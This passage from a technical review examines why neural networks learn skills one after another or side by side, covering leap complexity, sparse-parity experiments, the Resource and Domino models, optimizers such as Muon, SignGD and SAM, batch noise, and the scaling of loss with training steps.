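which has that same product as its last term. They trained the same five-layer network on each with SGD and identical settings. It learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no real progress on the single product. On the staircase, the terms appeared in the network's output in order of length.

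The calculation for a single neuron shows why. The term $x_1$ pushes $w_1$ directly. The term $x_1x_2$ then pushes $w_2$ in proportion to $w_1$, which is now large. This continues up the staircase, so the network only has to find one new bit at a time.

Abbe and colleagues (2023) extended this idea to staircases with missing steps. For a target written as a sum of products, the leap is the largest number of new variables that any product adds to those before it, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that SGD needs about $d^{\max(\text{leap}-1,\,1)}$ steps to learn the target, for almost every choice of the coefficients.

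| Target | New variables in each term | Leap | Steps for $d=100$, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1+z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 100 |
| $z_1z_2+z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 2, 2 | 2 | 100 |
| $z_1z_2z_3z_4$ | 4 | 4 | 1,000,000 |

Adding the term $z_1z_2$ to the four-variable product makes the whole target about 10,000 times faster to learn, even though the target now has an extra term.

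The leap also accounts for the control in the three-parity experiment. The original tasks use the bit sets {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4}. Their leap is 2, and the third set adds no new bits. In the control, the third set is {5, 6, 7, 8}, which adds four new bits and raises the leap to 4. The theory covers a network with a single output, trained with SGD on fresh examples. The experiment used three outputs and trained with Adam on a fixed set of examples, so only the direction of the prediction carries over. However, the three outputs share their hidden neurons, where the network has to find the bits.

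Dependence by itself doesn't guarantee a domino effect. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden neurons on the target

$$z_1 + z_1\cdots z_5 + z_1\cdots z_9 + z_1\cdots z_{14}$$

with 100 input bits. It learned the terms in that order, and the loss had a plateau before each. The terms add 1, 4, 4 and 5 new bits, and the times to learn them scaled roughly as $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$. The second term does build on the first, but the network still has to find four more bits, so a long wait separates them. This fails the condition that the second skill start promptly.

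A later skill can start promptly if it adds fewer new bits than the skills before it. The composite parity $y_3$ is the extreme case, since it adds none. The proofs don't cover this case. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of their conjecture for certain functions of Gaussian inputs and two-layer networks trained one layer at a time, but they showed that training moves from saddle to saddle only for functions whose leaps grow. It is still unknown whether training also does this when the leaps shrink.

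### Training without the component tasks

Whereas Liu and colleagues' control kept the two easy tasks and changed the hard one, Michaud and colleagues' removal test kept the hard task and removed the easy ones. Their task, compositional multitask sparse parity, extends the earlier design, in which control bits select the positions that determine the answer, by allowing several control bits to be on at once. The answer is then the parity of all the selected positions. The main experiment used 64 task bits and four control bits. The answer was a four-bit parity when one control bit was on and the 16-bit parity when all four were on.

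As noted in the first section, 27 of 40 networks learned the 16-bit parity when the training data included the component tasks, and 0 of 40 learned it without them. The networks trained with the component tasks learned those first, and the ones that went on to learn the 16-bit parity usually did so within 200 million samples, a tenth of the 2 billion allowed.

Leap complexity predicts such a difference. If we ignore the control bits, the 16-bit parity alone has a leap of 16 and would take about $64^{15}$, or $10^{27}$, steps. Adding the four components reduces the leap to 4, because the composite then adds no new bits, and the estimate falls to $64^3$, or about 260,000 steps. The networks needed far more samples than that, but the prediction for the composite alone is so far above 2 billion that constant factors hardly matter.

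Michaud and colleagues suggest that the network computes the four small parities in its first hidden layer and combines them in the second, so that learning the composite is like learning a four-bit parity. If so, networks with two hidden layers should do better than networks with one. The researchers repeated the joint training with a single hidden layer of the same width, 128 neurons, and also with a wider one that had about as many weights as the deeper network.

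| Network | Weights and biases | Learned the 16-bit parity |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, 128 neurons each | 25,602 | 27 of 40 |
| One hidden layer, 128 neurons | 9,090 | 19 of 40 |
| One hidden layer, 361 neurons | 25,633 | 16 of 40 |

A difference between 27 and 19 out of 40 could be due to chance. Speed is clearer evidence, because the deeper networks learned the composite much faster than either kind of shallow network. The wider shallow networks did no better than the narrow ones, so the advantage probably comes from depth rather than size.

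Networks with one hidden layer have no later hidden layer in which to combine finished parities, yet nearly half of them learned the composite when they were also trained on its components. Michaud and colleagues note that these shallow networks learned it faster than networks trained on the composite alone, so part of the benefit doesn't come from reusing early features in later layers. This fits the explanation that training on the components helps the network identify which bits matter. Depth adds a second benefit by letting later layers combine the component parities.

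It is unclear how much this tells us about ordinary training. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and point out that many narrow skills don't need broad training data. For example, a self-driving car doesn't have to learn from a large body of text first. A long parity is also an unusually severe test, because accounting for only 15 of its 16 bits is no better than guessing. On most composite tasks, a partial solution improves performance.

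### When the composite task contains its own steps

Minniti and colleagues studied a hierarchy of tasks in which learning the parent first helps much less. In their hierarchical sparse parity, the tasks form trees. Each task has its own pair of bits and computes their parity, $z$. A task at the root of a tree returns this parity. Every other task takes the answer of the task above it, its parent, and returns

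$$y = \operatorname{NAND}(y_{\text{parent}},\, z),$$

which is 0 if both inputs are 1 and is 1 otherwise. With NAND, unlike with addition of bits, moving a parity to another level generally changes the answer, so the hierarchy doesn't collapse into one long parity. The network sees the bits and a label for the task, but not the tree or the answers of the other tasks.

In one experiment, the trees had two levels and 48 tasks in total. Minniti and colleagues varied how often the child tasks appeared relative to their parents and counted how many children the networks learned before their parents. The count for each ratio covers 96 cases from three networks.

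| Frequency of child relative to parent | Child learned before its parent |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

When parent and child skills were nearly equally frequent, every parent was learned before its children. But when the children were five times as frequent, about three quarters of them were learned before their parents. Learning the parent first was therefore not strictly necessary, although the order at nearly equal frequencies alone would have suggested that it was.

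They also checked this against the loss. For the runs at a ratio of 5, they reconstructed the loss in two ways. The first counted a child as learned whenever it met their criterion, and the second also required its parent to have met it. The typical error was 0.070 bits without the parent requirement and 0.136 bits with it. At a ratio of 1.1, the two reconstructions were identical.

Writing out the child's answer shows why the parent is optional. Let $P$ and $Z$ be the parities of the parent's two bits and the child's own two bits, coded as $+1$ for even and $-1$ for odd. Then

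$$\operatorname{NAND} = \tfrac34 + \tfrac14P + \tfrac14Z - \tfrac14PZ.$$

The first two variable terms are two-bit parities, and the last is the four-bit parity built from them. The child's answer therefore forms a staircase with a leap of 2 by itself, and training on the child alone teaches the network the parent's parity. The same is true at every depth, because each further NAND adds a two-bit parity as a separate term. A four-bit parity alone has only the $PZ$ term, so its leap is 4. This probably explains why removing the components made the network fail in Michaud and colleagues' experiment, while learning the parent was optional here.

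The parent still has an advantage at equal frequencies. Its answer is $\tfrac12-\tfrac12P$, so the coefficient on its parity is twice as large as in the child's answer. Doubling the child's frequency makes up for the smaller coefficient, but the child also has two more terms to learn. This fits reasonably well with the results, in which the order reversed at a frequency ratio somewhere between 2 and 5.

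In a deeper hierarchy with 60 tasks, a task's learning time was almost exactly inversely proportional to its frequency. After allowing for frequency, each additional level multiplied learning time by about 1.14, so a task four levels down would take about 1.7 times as long as an equally frequent root task. Minniti and colleagues describe this slowdown as "not a strict prerequisite relation."

The formula explained 91.4% of the variation in learning times without depth and only 93.2% with it. In this hierarchy, a task's frequency matters far more than its place in the tree.

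### AND and OR in the Resource model

Liu and colleagues also added dependence to the Resource model by multiplying a skill's rate of learning by a factor $B$. For the three parities, with all frequencies set to 1, the third skill follows

$$\frac{du_3}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{B\,u_3}{u_1+u_2+u_3+N_0}, \qquad B = (1-u_1)^\gamma(1-u_2)^\gamma.$$

This is a soft version of AND, because $B$ is near 1 only if both prerequisites are well learned. The OR version uses the larger of $(1-u_1)^\gamma$ and $(1-u_2)^\gamma$, so either prerequisite is enough. The exponent $\gamma$ determines how well a prerequisite has to be learned.

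The paper gives $\gamma=0.01$, so the factor has almost no effect. At a skill level of 0.1, each prerequisite contributes $0.1^{0.01}=0.98$. With both prerequisites at that level, $B$ is 0.95, and the third skill already learns at nearly full speed.

To see what this does to the learning curves, divide the equation for $u_3$ by the one for $u_1$. The divisor cancels, leaving

$$\frac{d\ln u_3}{d\ln u_1} = B.$$

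The result depends on neither $\eta$ nor $N_0$, so adjusting them can't make up for a poor choice of $\gamma$. Since the first two skills rise together, we can easily calculate how much of the third the network has learned when the first two reach 90%.

| $\gamma$ | $B$ when both prerequisites are at 50% | $B$ when both are at 90% | Third skill's level when both reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 90% |
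| 1 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.53 | 32% |
| 7 | 0.00006 | 0.23 | 9% |

With the printed value of $\gamma$, all three skills rise together. In the experiment, the third skill must reach only 10% by the time the other two are complete, so $\gamma$ has to be about 7.

The printed value, $\gamma=0.01$, also conflicts with another of the paper's simulations. Liu and colleagues simulated a chain in which skill 1, the rarest, unlocks skill 2, which unlocks skill 3, the most frequent. They report that the skills complete in the order 1, 2, 3. With the printed value, the factors would be close to 1 almost immediately, and the most frequent skill would finish first unless the frequencies were nearly equal. The published curves therefore almost certainly come from a different exponent or formula. The paper's public code repository has notebooks for reproducing each figure, which should show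 which one was used.

There is a second problem with the equation. In its general form the divisor is still $\sum_j p_ju_j+N_0$, so a blocked skill claims a full share of the resources without using them. Suppose a prerequisite has frequency 0.1, the skill that depends on it has frequency 1 and stays blocked until the prerequisite is complete, and $N_0=0$. The prerequisite then needs

$$\eta t = \int_{0.1}^{1}\frac{0.1u+1}{0.1u}\,du = 0.9+10\ln 10 \approx 23.9$$

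to reach 90%, compared with 0.9 if it trained alone.

This contradicts the reasoning behind the model, in which each skill receives resources in proportion to its gradient. A blocked parity has a very small gradient, so it should receive very few resources. Including $B$ in the skill's term in the divisor would fix this, and the prerequisite would again complete at 0.9.

The correction matters for larger dependence graphs. Liu and colleagues simulate a hierarchy of seven skills in which the seventh descends from all the others. When they replaced two of the ANDs with ORs, the seventh skill was no longer the last to finish, because it no longer required every branch to be learned first. They also describe another skill that slows down when others begin and take up resources, and speeds up when others finish and free them. With $B$ in the divisor, a skill slows the others when it begins. The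 printed equation lacks this effect because its divisor counts the skill in full from the start.

A constant frequency also can't reproduce the plateau in learning a parity. To imitate the control with four unrelated bits, Liu and colleagues gave the third skill a frequency of 0.0045. This matched the first 2,000 steps, but after that the network learned faster than the model. They had to raise the frequency to 0.08 from then on, almost 18 times as high, to improve the match. Using the frequency to represent the growth of a parity's gradient can reproduce a curve after the fact, but it can't predict when the skill will start.

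### Complete or partly learned prerequisites

The calculation for a single neuron suggests that prerequisites don't have to be complete before the next skill starts improving. The three-parity run seems to suggest that they do, since improvement on $y_3$ became visible only after the network reached perfect accuracy on the other two tasks. But in the calculation, the push on the next weight is proportional to the weights the network has already learned, so it grows gradually and has no threshold.

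Partly learning a prerequisite can barely improve accuracy on the composite skill. Suppose a network combines $m$ component parities, each correct with probability $q$, and its errors on them are independent. The combined answer is right when the number of errors is even, which happens with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(2q-1)^m$.

| Accuracy on each component | Accuracy on a composite of two | Accuracy on a composite of four |
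|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 50.1% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 53% |
| 90% | 82% | 70% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% |

When a network is 75% accurate on each of four components, it is halfway from guessing to perfect on each one, but its accuracy on the composite is only three percentage points above chance. The composite would seem to start improving only when its components were nearly learned, even if the network had combined them from the beginning.

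If we measure skill from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), the signal for a composite of two parities is the product of the two skill levels. This corresponds to $\gamma=1$ in the Resource model, where the third skill is already 63% learned when the other two are complete. In the run by Liu and colleagues, the third skill started later than that. The extra delay may come from the composite's own plateau, because the network still has to grow the weights that combine the parts.

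Another result from Minniti and colleagues suggests that a component doesn't have to be fully learned before the skill that depends on it. They trained a network on 32 tasks, each the NAND of one private bit and a three-bit parity that it shared with seven other tasks. In the task they examined most closely, the network passed their 80% mark on the private bit at step 750 and on the shared parity at step 12,550. In between, the loss stayed close to half a bit, as expected for a network that has learned only the private bit, which determines the answer half of the time and otherwise leaves both answers equally likely. But the network first classified every example of the task correctly at step 11,400, which was 1,150 steps before it passed the 80% mark on the shared parity.

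This is a single run. Also, the 80% mark measures the strength of the network's response, which can still be weak when its answers are already right. So perfect accuracy on $y_1$ and $y_2$ in the three-parity run doesn't mean the network had finished learning them. The order of two events depends on which measure the experimenter uses for each.

Stopping training on the component tasks early would be a more direct test. An experimenter could train networks on these tasks to 60%, 75%, 90% or 99% accuracy, then remove them from the data and continue with the composite alone. If the prerequisites have to be complete, only the network trained to 99% should learn the composite quickly. If partial learning is enough, the time to learn the composite should fall steadily as component accuracy rises. The experimenter would have to keep the composite's share of each batch constant, and could save the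 relevant weights to check whether the network keeps the partly learned components after their examples are gone.

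## How optimizer, batch size and shared weights change the pattern

Starting from the same initial weights and using the same data, a network can learn two skills in sequence with one optimizer and side by side with another. The clearest example is Muon, which makes each update about equally strong in all directions of a weight matrix. Theorists usually study a simplified form called spectral descent, which leaves out momentum (Muon's running average of past gradients) and sets every nonzero singular value of the gradient to exactly 1.

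### Muon raises all modes together

In the two-layer linear network, gradient flow changes a mode's two strengths at the rates $b(\lambda-ab)$ and $a(\lambda-ab)$, which are tiny while $a$ and $b$ are near zero. If the weights start out aligned with the modes, these rates are the singular values of the two layers' gradients. Spectral descent replaces them with 1, so

$$\frac{da}{dt}=1, \qquad \frac{db}{dt}=1 \qquad \text{until } ab=\lambda.$$

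If $a$ and $b$ start near zero, both equal $t$, so their product is $t^2$ and the mode is fully learned at $t=\sqrt\lambda$. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath prove this in *To Use or not to Use Muon*.

For modes of strength 2 and 1, the two products are identical until $t=1$, when the weaker mode is fully learned. The stronger one keeps growing until $t=1.41$. There is no plateau, because $a$ and $b$ grow at a constant speed, even when they are small.

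The weaker mode finishes first only because it has a smaller value to reach. In this model, $\lambda$ determines both the strength of the signal and the value $ab$ must reach. If two modes must reach the same size and differ only in their weight in the loss, spectral descent finishes learning them at the same time.

Spectral descent has the same effect on attention heads without softmax, which gradient flow activates one at a time. Spectral descent makes the key, query and value weights of every head grow at the same constant rate, so their product grows as $t^3$ and differences in their initial weights stop mattering. Dragutinović and colleagues proved this for weights that start out aligned with the data. In their simulation of 20 heads on a task with two components, gradient descent activated only as many heads as the task required, while spectral descent activated all 20.

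### Why normalization can create or remove the sequence

These results seem to contradict the competition account, because SignGD also ignores the size of the gradient, and with SignGD this delayed the rare skill. But SignGD normalizes each entry of the gradient, while Muon normalizes each singular direction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, give a small example that makes the difference easy to see. A weight matrix has to store two facts, the capital of France and the capital of Italy. Each question is a vector, and the matrix has to turn it into the vector for the answer. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the matrices that link each question to its answer, $c_1$ and $c_2$ the frequencies of the facts, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ their unlearned parts. The direction that lowers the loss fastest is then proportional to

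$$c_1u_1A_1 + c_2u_2A_2.$$

The two question vectors are perpendicular, and so are the two answer vectors, so $c_1u_1$ and $c_2u_2$ are the singular values. Muon sets both to 1, so the model learns the two facts at the same speed, however rare one of them is.

In the example, the vectors lie along the coordinate axes. Each fact has its own entry in the matrix, and SignGD makes the same update as Muon. If we turn all the vectors by 45 degrees, the matrix becomes

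$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix} c_1u_1+c_2u_2 & c_1u_1-c_2u_2\\ c_1u_1-c_2u_2 & c_1u_1+c_2u_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

While $c_1u_1$ is larger than $c_2u_2$, all four entries are positive, and SignGD changes them all by the same amount. This improves the first fact and leaves the second unchanged. Muon still learns both together, because turning the vectors doesn't change the singular values.

The pattern depends on whether each skill has its own normalization or shares one with other skills. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that SignGD and spectral descent follow the same equations in a diagonal linear network, where each feature has its own chain of weights.

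By the same reasoning, Muon should produce a sequence when skills share a singular direction. A weight matrix with a single row has only one singular value, so Muon simply divides the whole gradient by its length. Two perpendicular skills in that row then compete as they do under SignGD with many random task vectors, and a skill 99 times rarer than the other again takes 2.1 times as long to complete.

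Skills in a real network probably fall between these extremes, because questions about related facts have overlapping vectors and a layer may store more facts than it has singular directions. Repeating the two-parity run with Muon would show how much normalization the two parities share.

Some evidence from language models suggests that Muon helps with rare skills. On a task that required knowing facts that appeared with very uneven frequencies, Wang and colleagues found that Adam and Muon both learned the common facts well, but Muon learned the rare ones better. They also trained a 160-million-parameter model, using Muon for some matrices and Adam for the rest.

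| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 3.92 |
| Query and key matrices of attention | 3.89 |
| Value and output matrices of attention, and feed-forward layers | 3.59 |
| All of these | 3.57 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the matrices that earlier research had identified as the main store of facts. This fits the two-fact example, but final losses don't show whether the model learned rare facts alongside common ones or just sooner than it would have with Adam.

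### Giving each skill its own weights

Splitting a network into separate parts also gives each skill its own normalization. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with two squares, $x^2$ and $y^2$, only about ten of the 1,000 training examples had a nonzero $y$. In a shared network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, $y^2$ usually took at least twice as long to learn as $x^2$, but in a split network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons in each half, the two usually took about the same time.

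Liu and colleagues counted a square as learned when its mean squared error fell below 0.001. If they averaged over all examples, this threshold was much easier to reach for $y^2$ than for $x^2$. Always answering zero for $y^2$ gives an error of only 0.002, whereas the best constant answer for $x^2$ gives 0.089. The network had to remove 99% of the error on $x^2$ but only half of the error on $y^2$. The delay in the shared network is more striking as a result, since the rare square was late even by an easier standard. The equal times in the split version also don't show that both squares were learned equally well.

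We can use the Domino model to estimate how much time splitting could save. Suppose a network with $N$ parameters has to learn $n$ skills of very different frequencies. Under SignGD, the network learns each skill at a speed proportional to the square root of the number of parameters that skill uses.

- In a shared network, each skill uses all $N$ parameters in turn. One skill takes a time proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, and all of them take $n/\sqrt N$.
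- In a network split into $n$ equal modules, each skill has $N/n$ parameters. It takes a time proportional to $\sqrt{n/N}$, and all the skills train at once.

Splitting therefore reduces the total time from order $n$ to order $\sqrt n$. With 100 skills, the split network finishes in the time the shared network needs to learn ten. However, the most frequent skill takes ten times as long to learn as in the shared network, where it comes first.

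(Muon could save more in the ideal case. In the two-fact example, adding the second fact doesn't slow the first, so a matrix with $d$ rows and $d$ columns could learn up to $d$ perpendicular facts in the time it takes to learn one.)

In practice, someone has to know how to divide the task. That is easy for two squares, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that we don't know in advance how to break a complex task into skills. They mention gradient routing as a promising approach. It uses masks to control which weights each example can change, but when they wrote, researchers had not yet scaled it up to language models.

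Separate modules also prevent skills from helping each other. In the three-parity run, the four-bit parity benefited from training alongside two smaller parities on the same bits. In its own module, it would not compete with the other tasks, but the network would have to find all four bits from that task alone.

### Small batches restore the order

In the equations for spectral descent, every update uses all the data. In practice, each Muon update uses only a batch, and *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that the resulting noise changes the pattern of learning.

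They model the noise in a mode's gradient as a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt\ell$, where $\ell$ is the current loss. In a two-layer linear network, the product $\theta_i=ab$ for mode $i$ then grows on average at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \sqrt{\theta_i}\;\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\lambda_i-\theta_i}{\sigma\sqrt{2\ell}}\right).$$

The error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Here it equals the probability that the noisy gradient has the right sign minus the probability that it has the wrong sign.

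For modes of strength 2 and 1, the loss starts at 2.5. If $\sigma=0.1$, the error function is practically 1 for both modes, as in full-batch training. If $\sigma=3$, it is 0.33 for the stronger mode and 0.17 for the weaker one, so their speeds differ by a factor of about two, as their gradients do.

When the noise is strong, the equation simplifies to

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} \approx \frac1\sigma\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\;\frac{\sqrt{\theta_i}\,(\lambda_i-\theta_i)}{\sqrt\ell}.$$

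All modes now have the same divisor, $\sqrt\ell$, which shrinks as the network learns. Noise thus replaces Muon's separate normalizations with a shared one, much like the divisor in the Resource model. The effect doesn't require bell-curve noise. Jacobs and Burkholz also derive it for some noise distributions with infinite variance, where it holds because normalization limits how much any single gradient can move the weights.

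In a network with $D$ layers, $\theta_i^{1-1/D}$ replaces $\sqrt{\theta_i}$. As $D$ grows, this factor approaches $\theta_i$, the factor that causes plateaus in two-layer networks under gradient flow. The table compares the cases for modes of strength 2 and 1, both starting at 0.0001.

| Training | Stronger mode's onset | Stronger mode completes | Weaker mode's onset | Weaker mode completes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
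| Gradient flow, 2 layers | 3.85 | 6.05 | 7.01 | 11.41 |
| Spectral descent, full batch, 2 layers | 0.44 | 1.33 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Spectral descent, strong noise, 2 layers | 0.45 | 2.56 | 0.63 | 3.62 |
| Spectral descent, strong noise, 20 layers | 2.96 | 5.14 | 5.30 | 9.50 |

(Each row has its own unit of time. In the last two rows, the clock also runs faster as the loss falls, which leaves the order of events unchanged.)

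With two layers, noise makes the stronger mode finish first again, but the two modes rise together for most of the run. For the weaker mode to start after the stronger one finishes, their strengths would have to differ by a factor of about 31. With 20 layers, a factor of two is enough.

The 20-layer case also meets the other conditions for a domino effect. Once the network has learned the stronger mode, the loss and the shared divisor are smaller, so the weaker mode takes about two thirds as many steps to rise as the stronger one did. Without the stronger mode, the weaker one would start rising after about half as many steps, as we would expect if the modes were competing.

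Jacobs and Burkholz trained two-layer networks to reproduce a 10-by-10 matrix with five nonzero singular values. Using Muon without momentum, the networks learned all five together when trained on the full batch, but one after another when trained on one example per batch. Adding momentum or changing the learning rate made little difference to the single-example runs. Jacobs and Burkholz note that their two-layer equation does not produce the pronounced delays seen in these runs. They suggest this may be because the equation's noise is equally strong in all directions, whereas the noise from a small batch is concentrated in a few.

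Their evidence from larger networks is less direct. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions a weight matrix uses. A matrix with ten equal singular values and the rest zero has an effective rank of 10. A network that learns its strongest directions first and stops before reaching the weakest should end up with a lower effective rank.

In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, smaller batches gave lower effective rank at every learning rate. The effective rank of the combined query and key matrices rose by about 42% from the smallest batches to the largest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when the learning rate was also scaled.

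These results fit the theory, but effective rank at the end of training doesn't show when the network learned each direction. The language models also saw the same amount of text at every batch size, so those with the largest batches took a quarter as many steps, which could by itself affect effective rank. Tracking the singular values throughout training would be a better test.

### Sharpness-aware minimization can reverse the order

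Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), another training method, can make a network learn weak features before strong ones. SAM searches for solutions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. At each step, it moves the weights a distance $\rho$ up the loss gradient, computes a new gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

*Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) found that two-layer diagonal linear networks trained with SAM to classify examples can rely on weak features early in training and gradually shift to strong ones.

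A case with one training example and two features, of sizes 1 and 2, shows why. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights on the two features, with the same values in both layers. Apart from a common factor, the equations of Moon and colleagues then give

$$\frac1{w_1}\frac{dw_1}{dt}=1-k,\qquad \frac1{w_2}\frac{dw_2}{dt}=2-4k,\qquad k=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{2(w_1^2+4w_2^2)}}.$$

Under gradient descent, $k$ is zero and the strong feature grows twice as fast as the weak one. Under SAM, $k$ is large while the weights are small, and it slows the strong feature four times as much as the weak one. At $k=0.4$, the weak feature grows at a rate of 0.6 and the strong one at 0.4. Later, when the weights have grown and $k$ has fallen to 0.2, the weak feature grows at 0.8 and the strong one at 1.2.

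The weak feature can determine whether the strong one grows. When $k$ is between 0.5 and 1, the weak feature grows while the strong one shrinks. If the weak feature grows enough to bring $k$ below 0.5, the strong one starts to grow. Without the weak feature, the strong one would keep shrinking, because its own shrinking raises $k$. A removal test would therefore make the strong feature look dependent on the weak one, although the network doesn't compute either from the other and they are connected only through the size of SAM's uphill step.

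If training continues until the loss approaches zero, this version of SAM eventually favors the same features as gradient descent. A version that moves every weight uphill by the same amount $\rho$ can change this outcome. In the two-layer, one-example case, Moon and colleagues prove that a feature shrinks to zero if its initial weights are below $\rho$, however strong it is.

### Effects on generalization

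The order of learning can affect what a network does on new inputs, even when it fits the training data perfectly. Dragutinović and colleagues showed this with a task that a network can solve by learning one general rule or by memorizing many special cases.

The task had seven input sources and seven output channels. Each source represented the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of vectors, and the network had to output the vector assigned to each number, which was the same on every channel. Each source and each channel had its own weights, but every example passed through a shared 64-by-64 layer. During training, each source appeared with only two of the channels, so training covered 14 of the 49 possible pairs.

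SGD and spectral descent both fitted the 14 training pairs. The network trained with SGD was also correct on the unseen pairs, and its shared layer had a rank of about four, the minimum for this task. The network trained with spectral descent memorized the training pairs separately and did poorly on the others. Its shared layer had a much higher effective rank.

Under gradient descent, a route through the shared layer that all pairs use receives gradient from all of them, so it grows faster than a route that only one pair uses. The general rule is in effect the most frequent skill, and SGD learns it before the special cases have grown. Spectral descent removes this head start, and did so here even with only 14 examples per batch, so small batches don't always restore the order.

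Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in a small transformer that had to continue sequences counting around a circle of eight numbers in fixed steps. They trained it on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested it on −2. The model did almost as well on −2 as on 2 when trained with SGD, but it did poorly with Muon and also seemed to fail with Adam.

SGD's advantage disappeared with cross-entropy loss, with layer normalization (which rescales the signals between layers) and with feed-forward layers. Language models normally use all three. The advantage also disappeared with smaller attention heads.

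Introducing the steps gradually during training didn't help when the optimizer was Muon. But a model trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, did learn the unseen step when the researchers switched on its weights gradually, head by head. Success varied greatly with the learning rate, so this is only weak evidence that the order in which weights grow affects what the model learns.

Learning in sequence helps only if the network learns the useful feature first. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to images of handwritten digits. The pixel's position indicated the digit, so a network could identify the digit from either its shape or the pixel. They then moved the pixel to the position for a different digit to see which feature the network relied on.

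The network trained with SGD relied on the handwriting for longer and still favored it at the end of training. The network trained with Muon began using the pixel earlier and ended up favoring it. Both networks had information about both features in their last hidden layer, so they differed in how much weight they gave each. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger feature and the SGD network learned it first. The Muon network then did better on images without the pixel.

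Noise can also change which solution a sign-based optimizer finds. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a 20-layer diagonal network on 40 examples to recover 100 coefficients, only five of which were nonzero. Full-batch sign descent fitted the examples with a wrong solution that used many coefficients. With one example per batch, or with artificial noise added to the gradient, sign descent found the correct five. With only two layers, noise helped but didn't fully recover the solution, which is consistent with the role of depth in their equations.

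On more standard tasks, Muon's features have generalized better. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), image networks trained with Muon did better on corrupted images than those trained with Adam or SGD, and their features were more useful for new tasks. Muon had the same advantages over Adam in language models with 124 million and 354 million parameters.

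The networks trained with Muon in those experiments also had a higher effective rank, measured on their hidden activity. But in the ImageNet runs of Jacobs and Burkholz, larger batches raised the effective rank of the weights and tended to lower accuracy, so effective rank alone is a poor guide to generalization. Muon may have had opposite results because finding one shared rule helps on the routing and counting tasks, whereas learning many different features, including rare ones, probably helps on photographs and ordinary text.

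## How long it takes to learn many skills

Most of the experiments so far involve two or three skills, but ordinary training data call for a great many. The time a network needs to learn them determines how fast its average loss falls. A common assumption is that frequencies follow a power law, so that the $n$-th most frequent skill has a frequency $p_n$ proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha>1$. If a network has fully learned the first $n$ skills and none of the others, its remaining loss is proportional to

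$$\sum_{i>n} i^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{n^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha-1}.$$

With $\alpha=2$, learning ten times as many skills cuts the loss to a tenth. The remaining question is how many skills the network learns in $S$ steps.

### Two predictions

In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, each skill is either learned or not, and the network learns skills in order of frequency. If the skills are independent and each takes a time proportional to $1/p_n$, skill $n$ takes a time of order $n^\alpha$. The network then learns about $S^{1/\alpha}$ skills in $S$ steps, and the loss falls as $S^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$. (Their own $\alpha$ is smaller by one, so they write the exponent as $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$.)

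Liu and colleagues used the Domino model, in which skills are learned one after another and each takes the same time, to derive a different exponent. In this model, skill $n$ is complete after a time proportional to $n$, and the loss falls as $S^{-(\alpha-1)}$.

| | Independent skills | One skill after another |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn skill $n$ | order $n^\alpha$ | order $n$ |
| Loss after $S$ steps | $S^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$ | $S^{-(\alpha-1)}$ |
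| Skills learned in 100 times as many steps, $\alpha=2$ | 10 times as many | 100 times as many |
| Loss after 100 times as many steps, $\alpha=2$ | 10 times lower | 100 times lower |

(The passage where Liu and colleagues derive these exponents swaps their labels, giving the independent exponent a D for Domino and the serial one a Q for quanta. It also has $S\propto n^{-\alpha}$ where the argument needs $n^{\alpha}$. Their later discussion assigns the exponents correctly.)

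Both models assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so both predict that the loss falls with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^{-(\alpha-1)}$. Serial learning therefore gives equal exponents for parameters and steps, while independent learning gives a smaller exponent for steps. These predictions can be compared with results from language models even though nobody knows $\alpha$ for them.

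### Overlapping skills and wasted updates

When skill frequencies follow a power law, neighboring skills are too close in frequency for the network to learn them in the strict sequence of the Domino model. With $\alpha=2$, by the time the network finishes learning skill $n$, it has started on all skills up to about number $4.7n$, which is 22 times rarer than skill $n$.

The linear growth in learning time survives this overlap. Without waste, the Resource model's time formula makes the elapsed time equal to the sum of all skill levels, in units of $1/\eta$. When skill $n$ reaches 90%, skill $j$ is at $1-0.1^{(n/j)^\alpha}$. For large $n$, adding these levels up gives

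$$\eta t_n \approx (\ln 10)^{1/\alpha}\,\Gamma\!\left(1-\tfrac1\alpha\right) n,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This comes to $2.7n$ for $\alpha=2$, $4.7n$ for $\alpha=1.5$ and about $22n$ for $\alpha=1.1$. The cost per completed skill rises as $\alpha$ approaches 1, because the network spends more of its time on skills it hasn't yet completed.

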